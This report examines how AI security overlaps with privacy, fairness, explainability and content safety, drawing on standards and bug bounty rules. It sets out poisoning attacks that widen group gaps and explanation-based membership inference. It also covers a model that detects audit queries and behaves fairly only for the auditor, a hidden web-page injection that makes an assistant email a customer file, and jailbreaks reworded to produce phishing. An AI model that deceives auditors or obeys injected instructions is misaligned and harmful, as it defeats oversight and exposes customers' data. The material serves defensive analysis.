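A strong differential privacy guarantee arguably makes reusing data more acceptable, because it removes one of the dangers. A hospital deciding whether to let researchers train a model on old patient records could reasonably give weight to a low ε. But someone still has to decide whether the research justifies using the records, and the patients may have a view on that.

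Differential privacy can make it harder for people to find out how their data were used. A customer who suspected that the bank had trained a model on her messages could try membership inference herself, and a positive result would be some evidence, though not proof. But the noise added to stop the landlord from doing this would stop her too. NIST describes a similar conflict in ordinary data systems, where an organisation may encrypt or scatter data so thoroughly that it can't read them itself, and so can't give people copies of their own data when they ask. The bank could avoid the problem by recording which data it used for each model and answering customers' questions from that record.

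### How standards bodies divide privacy from security

ISO and IEC cover AI security and AI privacy in separate documents. They published ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on security threats and compromises, on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). They registered the final draft of the privacy document, ISO/IEC 27091, for approval on 13 July 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026) and don't appear to have published the standard since.

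SC 27 is responsible for both documents, but ISO/IEC 27091 belongs to its working group on identity management and privacy technologies (ISO/IEC, 2025), not to the group that wrote ISO/IEC 27090. Privacy is still more closely related to AI security than fairness or explainability, which belong to another subcommittee.

According to its scope clause, ISO/IEC 27091 offers guidance on "privacy risks" in AI systems and machine-learning models throughout the life cycle, including how to evaluate and treat them. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090's "threats and compromises", this wording does not require an attack, so it can cover a bank's authorised use of its own data. The consultant's commentary in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* supports this reading with two examples of how AI may erode privacy, by linking personal information from separate sources back to individuals and by inferring sensitive details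 about them. The health inference would fit the second example well. But the standard will be guidance, so even a bank that adopted it could choose to keep making such inferences.

SC 27 has also loosened the connection between privacy and security in management standards. The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701, on managing personal information, was an extension of ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002. The 2025 edition is a standalone standard, according to *ISO/IEC 27701:2025 published*, an article by the testing and certification company Kiwa. This makes sense if privacy is more than a branch of security, although an organisation still needs good security to manage privacy well.

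CoSAI seems to have moved in the other direction when it renamed its governance workstream. CoSAI (2024) called it "AI Security and Privacy Governance" in its charter, but now calls it "AI Security Risk Governance" on its website and "AI Risk Governance" in the workstream's online repository. CoSAI doesn't appear to have given a reason for dropping "privacy".

Removing the word "privacy" probably didn't remove any work. Google is a founding member, and its announcement, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, already called the workstream "AI security governance". The announcement and the charter also describe nearly the same products: a taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard. CoSAI's mission statement still includes "AI security and privacy techniques".

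Whichever of the three names it had, the workstream would have been more useful for stopping the landlord than for deciding whether to reuse the helpdesk messages. The privacy risks that the charter lists, such as membership inference and model inversion, all involve extracting information from a system without permission. A member company that wanted advice on reusing its customers' messages would do better to consult NIST's Privacy Framework or, once it is available, ISO/IEC 27091.

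## Fairness and explainability: separate aims that security measures affect

Privacy overlaps with security because a single data theft can violate both. Fairness and explainability usually fall outside security, since a system can be unfair or opaque with no attacker present. A bank's credit model can be unfair without any tampering because it learned from loan officers' biased refusals, and a neural network with millions of parameters is opaque as soon as the bank trains it.

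Even so, attackers can target fairness, some security measures can make a model less fair, and explanations can help attackers. Researchers first demonstrated most of these effects between 2019 and 2021, on models far smaller than today's leading ones. The results are good evidence that the effects exist, but weak evidence of their size in current systems.

### Measuring a gap between groups

There are many measures of fairness. One of the most common, which Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, call the equality of opportunity difference, is the gap between two groups' true-positive rates. In lending, the true-positive rate is the share of sound borrowers whom the model approves. Suppose another of the bank's models produced these results:

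| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sound borrowers | 800 | 500 |
| Sound borrowers approved | 640 | 300 |
| Other applicants approved | 20 | 30 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 66% | 33% |

The gap in true-positive rates is 20 percentage points. Other measures compare the shares of all applicants approved, whether or not they were sound borrowers. The gap in these approval rates is 33 points, and group B's rate is half of group A's. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of unfairness.

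If the bank approved another 100 sound borrowers from group B, both true-positive rates would be 80% and the first gap would disappear. But the bank would then approve 43% of group B's applicants and 66% of group A's, a ratio of about 0.65, so the model would still fail the four-fifths rule. Security tests can't determine which measure matters more, so the bank has to decide.

The true-positive rate also depends on accurate records of who was a sound borrower, so a fairness test is unreliable if an attacker can alter its test data. Suppose an attacker changed the records of the 200 sound borrowers whom the model refused in group B, marking them as bad risks. The bank would count only 300 sound borrowers in the group, all of them approved. It would calculate a true-positive rate of 100%, and the model would seem to favour group B.

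### Poisoning that targets fairness

Most research on data poisoning concerns attacks that make a model less accurate. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed one that widens the gap between two groups while leaving accuracy largely intact:

1. The attacker takes a record at random and reverses its label, for example from "repaid" to "defaulted".
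2. They add the record to the training data and train the model.
3. Using clean data, they measure how far the model favours the advantaged group over the other.
4. They calculate which small change to the record's other details would increase that advantage, make the change and retrain the model.
5. They repeat this until further changes make almost no difference.

The attacker keeps every detail within the range found in genuine records, so that the fake doesn't stand out.

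Solans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data and on a well-known dataset about reoffending, which covers 6,167 people in Broward County, Florida. On both datasets, it made the models less fair and affected their accuracy less. On the Florida data, an ordinary poisoning attack designed to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness.

The attacker doesn't need access to the real model. An attack designed on a substitute model trained on similar data also worked. On the Florida data, however, its effects became erratic once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Attacks designed for logistic regression, a simple type of model, worked well against some other types but less well against decision trees and random forests.

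On the synthetic data, the attack widened the gap mainly by making the model give favourable results to more people in the advantaged group who didn't deserve them. The model also refused fewer deserving people in the disadvantaged group, so a bank that monitored only that group's true-positive rate would have seen an improvement during the attack.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested two further kinds of attack on three datasets, including one of German credit records, and compared the results for men and women. The simpler one is called an "anchoring" attack. If women are the disadvantaged group, the attacker picks a woman with good credit and adds copies of her record marked as bad credit. The attacker also picks a man with bad credit and adds copies of his record marked as good. The model learns to treat people like her more harshly and people like him more leniently.

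Like the attack by Solans and colleagues, the second kind uses optimisation, but it lets the attacker choose how much to damage accuracy and how much to damage fairness. It harmed fairness more than any other attack in the comparison. Both kinds adjust the fake records to get past software that looks for unusual data.

But these attacks need a lot of fake data. Mehrabi and colleagues tested ratios of poisoned to genuine records such as one to ten, and as high as one to one. Even at one to ten, an attacker would have to slip 5,000 fakes past a bank with 50,000 genuine records. A later paper, *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021), presents a framework for attacking both accuracy and fairness. None of these results shows how easily someone could bias a large modern model.

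Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this to skew loan decisions for profit, or to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. Either would be a security problem, but a security team that checked only the model's overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. The team would also need to measure the gap between groups.

The same mathematics can make a model fairer. Solans and colleagues mention earlier research on "antidote" data, which developers add to a training set to reduce unfairness. Antidote and poisoned records may both be artificial, but adding poisoned records is an attack because the model's owner didn't agree to it.

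### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy protects training data by capping each record's influence and adding noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that the resulting loss of accuracy can fall mainly on small groups.

Their clearest experiment used images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 images of each of the other digits. They then compared the model's accuracy on eights and on twos:

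| Training method | Accuracy on twos | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Differentially private | 98% | 77% |

The error rate rose from 1% to 2% on twos and from 3% to 23% on eights. Capping or noise alone raised the error rate on eights only to 7%, so most of the increase came from combining them.

The gap arose during training, when the model adjusted itself after each batch of 256 images. A typical batch contained only two or three eights, and because the model was still bad at them, each one called for a large adjustment. Capping cut these adjustments to the limit set for every image, and the noise then obscured much of what was left. Training for longer didn't close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

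That guarantee was weak because the model's ε of 6.23 still allows a membership inference attack to reach a true-positive rate of up to 99.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Actual attacks may fall well below this limit. A bank could therefore make its model less fair without gaining strong formal protection.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects in data about people. They trained a model to classify faces by gender on 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and differential privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. They also trained a model to classify tweets as positive or negative on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Differential privacy reduced accuracy much more for the tweets in African-American English.

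Differentially private training doesn't always reduce accuracy more for smaller groups. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one case in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for an under-represented one. But on Adult and Dutch, two datasets about people, the minority group didn't always lose more accuracy than the majority. The loss also depends on the type of model and how complicated the group's data are, so a bank has to measure the loss for each group because it can't predict it from the number of customers alone.

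### Adversarial training and harder classes

Adversarial training is a defence against evasion. The developer alters each training image in the way most likely to fool the current model, then trains the model to classify the altered image correctly.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images divided equally among ten classes. The table gives error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

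| Class | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary model misclassified every image under attack, so adversarial training helped all four classes, but it helped cars far more than cats. It also widened the gap between the error rates for cats and cars on images that were not attacked, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points.

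However, the error rate roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so the wider gap might only reflect a less accurate classifier. Xu and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered it with a mathematical model of two classes, one more varied than the other. The more varied class is harder to classify, and defending against attacks shifts the dividing line in favour of the easier class.

Suppose, for example, that a single measurement has to separate two equally common classes. The measurement is normally distributed in each class, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the easy class, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the hard class. The cut-off with the fewest errors is about −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

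Suppose an attacker can move any measurement by 1 towards the other class. A developer preparing for this has to treat the averages as −1 and 1, and the best cut-off becomes about 0.24. Without an attack, this cut-off misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 18.9% of the hard class. The average error rate rises by less than two percentage points, but the gap between the two classes' error rates more than doubles.

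Developers can reduce the problem. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to classes with high error rates and trained the model to withstand larger changes to images in those classes. This cut the error rate under attack for the worst class from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error rate without an attack rose from 15.5% to 17%. A later method, in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), also narrowed the gap between classes significantly, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still calls the fairness of adversarially trained models unsatisfactory.

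These experiments concern classes of images rather than groups of people. Their results would matter for fairness in lending if one group contained more applicants who are hard to classify, such as freelancers with irregular incomes. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face identification system could protect ethnic groups unequally, but they didn't test one.

### What explanations reveal about people

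Many explanation tools give each part of a model's input a number showing how much it influenced the decision. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) uses these numbers for membership inference, which means guessing whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to make a model confident about the records it learns from, so small changes to one of those records hardly affect the result. The influence numbers for such a record therefore tend to be small and similar. The attacker measures how much the numbers vary and guesses that the record was in the training data if the variation is below a threshold.

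Shokri and colleagues ran this attack on six datasets. Half the records they tested were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital records, each with hundreds or thousands of details per person. It failed on images and on the two datasets with relatively few details per person, one from the US census and one about diabetic patients.

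Overfitting explains part of the difference. The Texas model was 98% accurate on its training data but only 52% accurate on new data, so its outputs differed greatly between training records and new ones. The census model was 85% accurate on both. A well-trained credit model with a few dozen inputs may therefore reveal little in this way.

An attacker who could already calculate the model's error on the record also learned nothing new from the explanation. The explanation matters most when a service returns only a decision and an explanation, without confidence scores.

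Tools that explain a decision by showing the past cases that most influenced it carry a more obvious risk. A bank that used one would disclose its customers' records. When the data was detailed enough, Shokri and colleagues could recover almost the entire training set. They also found that members of minorities were at high risk of exposure, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model. Such explanations would therefore harm privacy, and do so unequally.

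Shokri and colleagues suspected that the explanation tools LIME and SmoothGrad, which test a model on many altered versions of an input, resist membership inference. Neither tool helped their attacks. The evidence that LIME resists them was fairly weak, because LIME was so slow that they could run only small tests, and in one of those the attack using ordinary explanations also failed.

Later research casts doubt on that suspicion. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. One attack, by Liu and colleagues, uses tools including LIME and SmoothGrad to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measures how quickly the model loses confidence. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly identifies 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images. A version without explanations also did well, so the explanations account for only part of the attack's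 success.

The review also covers counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision, such as "you would have been approved with €200 more income a month". Pawelczyk and colleagues used the size of the necessary change to infer whether a person's data was in the model's training set, an attack called membership inference. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, one version of the attack correctly identified 5.13% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 1%. On two other datasets, several versions did little better than guessing. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe.

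An explanation can also reveal personal details about its recipient, even if their data wasn't used to train the model. Suppose a simple credit score adds 0.002 points for each euro of income above the average of €30,000, and a customer's explanation shows that her income added 10 points. Anyone who sees the explanation and knows how the score works can calculate that she earns €35,000. Toma and Kikuchi, also in the review, prove that a person's inputs to a simple linear model can be recovered exactly from Shapley values, a widely used explanation method. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it protects the training records and hers isn't among them, so the bank should treat the explanation as confidential.

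### Explanations that help copy a model

Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed for model extraction. Milli and colleagues showed this in 2019 with gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if each input changed slightly. If a bank calculates a credit score by multiplying each input by a fixed weight and adding the results to a constant, the gradient is the list of weights. One explanation therefore reveals everything except the constant, which an attacker can work out if the bank also discloses the score.

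More complicated models take more queries to copy. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Milli's team trained a copy of a small digit-recognition model to 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only the predicted digit. For two larger image models, gradients cut the number of queries roughly tenfold.

An attacker who receives gradients makes fewer queries, but each one returns much more data. The digit images have 784 pixels, so one gradient contains 784 numbers and ten contain 7,840. This difference affects defences such as the query-rate limits that ETSI requires. A bank that allows 100 queries a day because each returns only "yes" or "no" should reconsider that limit before adding explanations.

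Later work confirms that explanations can help attackers extract models, but how much they help varies. In one study in the review, an attacker needed 20 million queries to build an image model with 81% accuracy without gradients, and 2.5 million with them. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactual explanations, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method needed. A counterfactual describes a case just across the line between refusal and approval, so an attacker can use it to locate that line.

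Almost all this evidence comes from tabular data and images. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature attacks on language models' explanations, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots that explain their answers in words.

### Explanation tools and dishonest owners

Explanations can also mislead an auditor. LIME explains a decision by making many altered versions of an application, recording the model's answers and fitting a simple formula to them. Some of these versions may be impossible. For example, changing only the age on a 45-year-old's application might produce a 20-year-old who has worked for 25 years.

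A dishonest owner can exploit this. According to Shokri and colleagues, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can tell the tool's artificial queries apart from normal ones. It can then give fair answers to the tool and biased answers to real applicants, and so pass the audit.

This deception resembles an attack, but most definitions of AI security don't cover it, because the model does what its owner wants. An auditor could guard against it by checking both the model's explanations and its recorded decisions on genuine applications, though a dishonest owner might falsify those records too.

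### Explanations for investigators and ETSI TS 104 224

Explanations can also help defenders. Shokri and colleagues found that wrongly labelled training records sometimes strongly influenced a model's decisions. If the bank's investigators asked which records had most influenced the refusals in group B, the tool might lead them to the entries that the outsider changed. They would still need access records to find out who made the changes.

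The same tool would expose other customers' records if the bank put it on its public website. The bank could reasonably give the tool to investigators, the influence numbers for each case to loan officers, and a short list of reasons to applicants. Deciding who may see which explanation is ordinary access control, so the security team should be involved even if another team chooses the explanation method.

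ETSI's security committee has published a specification, TS 104 224, "Explicability and transparency of AI processing". *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025), a presentation by the committee's chair, describes it as covering the design of AI platforms that can "give support to claims of explainability and transparency of decisions". That aim is broader than the recommendation in EN 304 223, which concerns people responsible for a system's outputs.

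The scope line doesn't mention attacks or investigations, but a platform that keeps the evidence needed to explain a refusal would probably keep some of what an investigator needs, such as the version of the model that made the decision. Cadzow also says the committee's original problem statement describes bias, ethics and explainability as "broader challenges" of AI systems. ETSI's security experts have therefore treated explainability as related to their work, even though it isn't a security property.

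### Testing the properties together

Averages can hide the effects of a security measure on a small group. Suppose 5% of the bank's applicants belong to such a group, and differential privacy reduces the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points for them and by 1 point for everyone else. Overall accuracy falls by 1.95 points, so a security team that allowed a loss of up to 2 points would approve the change.

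The bank should therefore repeat certain tests whenever it changes the system:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Adding differential privacy | Accuracy and true-positive rate for each group |
| Adding adversarial training | Error rates for each class and group, with and without an attack |
| Accepting new training data | Gap between groups, using separately protected test data |
| Giving customers explanations | Membership inference and model extraction, with and without the explanations |

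How much an explanation raises an attack's success rate matters more than the success rate alone. Oksuz and colleagues recommend keeping the attacker's method, knowledge and number of queries the same and changing only whether the attacker sees an explanation. In one study in their review, an attack on a model trained on brain-wave recordings was 58% accurate without counterfactual explanations and 77% accurate with them. If the attack had been 77% accurate either way, withholding the explanations would have made the model harder to understand without protecting anyone.

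These results strongly support testing the properties together, but joint testing does not require one committee to write all the standards. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the problem with differential privacy by measuring accuracy separately for each group, which a security team can do without changing its definition of security. A security standard could require developers to repeat the tests in a bias standard after any change that might affect the results, and the bias standard could require them to protect their test data from tampering. Each committee would need to add only a sentence or two if the two standards used compatible definitions and the tests existed.

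## Content safety, jailbreaks and misuse

Bias and opacity usually involve no attacker. Harmful output is harder to separate from security because people often obtain it by the same means they use to attack a system. A language model receives instructions and other material in one stream of text, so carefully worded text can make an assistant hand over another user's file or make a chatbot write abuse. Almost everyone would report the leaked file to a security team, but people agree much less about whether to report the abuse there, which makes content safety the most disputed part of the boundary.

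### A leaked file, a phishing email and an insult

Suppose a bank employee uses an AI assistant that can read her files and send email:

1. An attacker publishes a web page about mortgage rates and adds instructions in text that a human reader won't notice.
2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the page.
3. The assistant processes the hidden text along with her request and follows it.
4. It emails a customer's loan file to the attacker.

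The employee had allowed the assistant to read the file and to send email, but nobody had allowed it to send this file to a stranger. The bank's file is no longer confidential, and the person who caused this had no right to use the assistant.

A phishing email can also begin with a crafted prompt:

1. A criminal asks a public chatbot for a message that appears to come from a bank's head office, and the chatbot refuses.
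2. He rewords the request until the chatbot writes the message.
3. He sends it to a clerk, who types her password into a fake login page.
4. He uses the password to enter the bank's systems.

The last step is unauthorised access by any definition, but it is a conventional attack on the bank. The dispute is about the second step. The criminal has an account with the chatbot and typed into its normal text box. He took no data and changed no files, but he obtained a message that the developer meant to withhold.

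A chatbot can insult someone without a crafted prompt. For example, a customer might ask a bank's chatbot an ordinary question about mortgages and get a demeaning remark about people from her district, which the chatbot picked up from its training data. She would read the same words if someone had planted such remarks in the data, as Twitter users did with Tay, but in that case there would be an attacker.

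| | Leaked file | Phishing email | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Author of the web page | The chatbot's user | Nobody |
| Victim | Employee, bank and borrower | Clerk and bank | Customer and her neighbours |
| Asset | The loan file | At most, the model's writing ability; later, the clerk's password | None, except perhaps the bank's reputation |
| What was unauthorised | Sending the file to a stranger | Using the chatbot for fraud, if its terms forbid this; later, logging in as the clerk | Nothing |

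The three traditional security properties don't settle the case of the phishing email. The chatbot remains available and reveals nothing confidential, but its integrity is debatable. Writing fraudulent messages against the developer's wishes fits the definition of an integrity violation in NIST's taxonomy of attacks quite well. But the taxonomy lists misuse as a separate goal, so Vassilev and colleagues probably wouldn't classify it this way.

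### What CoSAI's charter leaves open

CoSAI's charter is clear about each outcome, since it includes prompt injection but excludes phishing content and hateful content. It is less clear about methods because it never mentions jailbreaks. CoSAI describes prompt injection as "injecting malicious inputs", which fits both what the criminal typed and the hidden text on the web page. Advice from the coalition on making models resist malicious inputs would probably also reduce phishing, even though phishing content is out of scope.

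CoSAI's charter doesn't explain the phrase "scaled abuse prevention", which may refer to controls on accounts. OpenAI (2026) rewards outsiders for reporting ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, and evade bans. If CoSAI means something similar, its scope includes a criminal's 5,000 fake accounts but not the phishing emails he produces with them.

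### "Contrary to its intended use"

The draft European standard prEN 18282, from CEN-CENELEC, defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which someone gives an AI system crafted input containing instructions "in order to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use". Indirect prompt injection has the same purpose, but the attacker embeds the instructions in data that the system processes later.

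The leaked file is a clear case of indirect injection. The phishing email looks like direct injection, since the criminal crafted an input that contained instructions, and few developers intend their chatbots for fraud. The definition doesn't require a particular kind of output or a victim other than the provider, so most jailbreaks seem to meet it.

A note to the definition of indirect injection supports this reading. According to the note, the instructions in an indirect injection don't come explicitly from the user at the time of the interaction. This implies that in a direct injection they may, so JTC 21 expected some attackers to be users. The draft's introduction also mentions "foreseeable misuse" as a factor in deciding how much protection is appropriate.

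However, the definition covers only attacks. The criminal didn't destroy, steal or alter anything belonging to the chatbot's developer, so his prompt is an attack only if it is an "unauthorized use of an asset", which it probably is if the terms of use forbid fraud. Requiring the use to be unauthorized also excludes harmless cases. A customer who gets the bank's mortgage chatbot to write a birthday poem isn't using it as intended, but she hasn't attacked it unless the bank forbids that use.

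The draft's general definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", but a user who has agreed to a developer's terms isn't obviously a third party, for much the same reason that the engineer who sabotaged the bank's training file wasn't. If users can't be third parties, much of the definition of direct injection serves no purpose, which is another reason to delete the word "third".

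"Intended use" also varies from one product to another, so the same prompt and output could be an attack on one system and ordinary use of another. For example, some companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. If a supplier sold them a chatbot for writing these emails, the criminal's request would match the product's intended use exactly.

The breadth of the definition may matter less in practice than it seems to, because JTC 21 wrote the draft mainly for high-risk systems, and a public chatbot that writes emails usually isn't one. A more typical case would be a bank that uses a language model to read loan applicants' letters. An applicant might hide an instruction in his letter telling the model to recommend approval. Nobody would need to judge whether any text was offensive to recognize this as an attack on a lending decision.

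### How Microsoft and Google sort reports

Companies that sell AI systems constantly have to sort such cases. Many run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, and the rules of these programmes show which faults the companies treat as vulnerabilities.

In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft counts prompt injection as a vulnerability if the unintended output has "a specific security impact". An injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on their behalf, is rated "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "Important" if the victim has to click something. The file leak would get one of these ratings, depending on whether asking for a summary counts as an action by the victim.

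Microsoft puts harmful output on a separate list of content-related issues. It decides whether each issue is in scope for investigation but does not rate its severity. The list includes hate speech, "malicious uses" and fairness, and the fairness entry covers biased outcomes as well as biased text. Microsoft therefore draws the boundary close to where CoSAI does, with unfair treatment on the same side as hateful text.

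Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's consumer AI assistant, pays between $250 and $30,000 for a qualifying report. It typically pays nothing for content-related issues, which researchers report through the same portal under the label "AI derived harm". It usually pays nothing for prompt injections either, unless they have a security impact on "users other than the attacker".

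This test works well for the leaked file. It works less well for the phishing email, because the clerk it harms is not the attacker but may never have used Copilot, so she may not be a user either.

Google also gives most weight to an attack's effect. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme that Google launched in October 2025 covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval or change a victim's account or data. It excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, meaning cases where a model doesn't behave as its developer intended. In the case of the leaked file, reporting the hidden instruction alone would probably earn nothing, while reporting the theft it causes could earn up to $15,000.

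Google's earlier rules worked similarly. According to Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, the 2023 criteria covered injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer to a dangerous question when the answer was already online.

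The current programme does cover one route to phishing. SecurityWeek reports that researchers can earn a reward for an attack that inserts lasting web code into a Google-branded page, if the result could convincingly deceive other visitors. The criminal's email would also deceive people, but he would be using Google's product to write a message rather than altering a Google page.

Google used to handle AI reports as part of a programme on abuse, but now has a separate programme for them. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the separate programme and its improved rules gave researchers more clarity about scope and rewards. One panel now reviews all rewards and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse rules or the security rules. This is sensible because a researcher doesn't lose money by putting a report in the wrong category.

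### How OpenAI and Anthropic sort reports

OpenAI has separate public programmes for security and safety. A 2025 version of the security programme's rules excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations and getting a model to write malicious code, unless they had an additional, directly verifiable security impact. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and directed researchers to a feedback form.

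OpenAI's safety programme, which started in March 2026, accepts problems that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its scope includes hidden instructions that hijack a victim's AI agent and make it leak data. The file leak, which Microsoft rates as a security vulnerability, could therefore be a safety problem at OpenAI. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI's safety and security teams both assess reports and move them between the programmes.

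To qualify, such a hijacking has to work at least half the time. An injection that worked one time in ten wouldn't qualify, but if 1,000 employees asked their assistants to summarise the page, the attacker could still expect about 100 files. The threshold makes reports easier to check, but it doesn't measure how much harm an attack can do.

OpenAI's safety bug bounty programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI has raised the top reward in its security programme to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

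Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits its public programme to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks researchers to email them to a separate address. The rules don't mention prompt injection. The file leak could fall inside or outside the programme, because it results from a model's response but ends in the theft of data.

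| Company | Leaked file | Phishing email | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $15,000 for stolen data | No reward; report within the product | No reward; report within the product |
| Microsoft | A vulnerability if it affects another user | A content issue, typically unpaid | A content issue, typically unpaid |
| OpenAI | Up to $7,500 under the safety programme | Outside both public programmes | Generally outside both public programmes |
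| Anthropic | Unclear | Separate email address | Separate email address |

Bounty rules are only rough evidence of what a company considers a security problem, because they also reflect what it has the capacity to check and what it wants outsiders to attempt. Microsoft and Anthropic both exclude denial-of-service attacks, even though overloading a system until nobody can use it clearly threatens availability. Anthropic also excludes compromises involving an insider, though it presumably still considers insiders a threat.

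Bounty rules can also conflict with a standard. CEN-CENELEC's definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model), but Microsoft states that extracting a system prompt isn't a vulnerability.

### Paying for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes, but both pay for the most serious ones through programmes that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers across a wide range of prompts rather than depending on the details of a particular question, as a narrow jailbreak does.

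Anthropic's programme concerns biological threats and works in stages:

1. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biological questions.
2. It also gives them free access to a model with its current classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges.
3. The researchers look for a single method that gets the model to answer the questions.
4. Anthropic grades how detailed and accurate the answers are, and pays on a sliding scale.

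The maximum reward has more than doubled since August 2024, when Anthropic offered $15,000. OpenAI runs a similar programme on biological risks, and in July 2026 it doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

In some ways, these companies treat such jailbreaks like security flaws. They pay outsiders to find them and give the largest rewards for the most serious results. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which announced an earlier round, described a universal jailbreak as "a vulnerability".

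In its public programme, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find and asks only that they coordinate the timing. But in its jailbreak programme, it forbids them to disclose any jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. One likely reason is that a software flaw becomes mostly harmless once everyone has installed the patch, whereas a jailbreak might still work on another company's model.

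### The case for treating a bypass as a security failure

Some people argue that a bypassed safeguard is a failed security control, even if the model's output is harmless. For example, a developer might train its chatbot to refuse to help with fraud and add a classifier to catch what the training misses. On this view, a criminal who studies these defences and gets past them has defeated a security control.

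This argument fits the adversary test well, because the criminal adapts to each refusal and acts against the wishes of whoever controls the system. Stopping him takes skills that security teams already have, such as simulating attacks, studying logs and limiting retries from suspicious accounts.

The argument also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's reason for excluding jailbreaks from its security programme. A developer usually can't correct a jailbreak by changing one line of code, but the same is true of prompt injection, and OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injection when a victim's agent leaks data. The difficulty of correcting a flaw therefore can't fully explain why OpenAI rewards reports of one and not the other, and the presence of a hijacked user explains the difference much better.

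### The case for treating harmful content as a policy question

The opposing view is that someone must decide which content is harmful before anyone can say a safeguard has failed, and that security engineers have no special competence to decide this. For example, a history teacher might ask a chatbot to write wartime propaganda for a class discussion. An engineer can measure how often the chatbot refuses such requests, but whether it should refuse depends on its users, the law and the developer's values.

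Cybersecurity has the same difficulty. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic counts taking malware apart to see how it works as a benign activity, along with fixing flaws and responding to incidents. But a defender and a criminal may ask nearly the same question about the same malware. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, has a wide "safety margin", so its classifiers block some requests that may be harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that many users have found the safeguards too broad. Deciding how many legitimate requests to block in order to stop one dangerous one is a matter of policy.

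Google objects for more practical reasons, and told researchers that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek. Reports about content have to include information such as the model and the context, and Google collects these reports through its products. A bounty programme also works best when a researcher can reproduce a flaw, and an offensive reply might occur only once.

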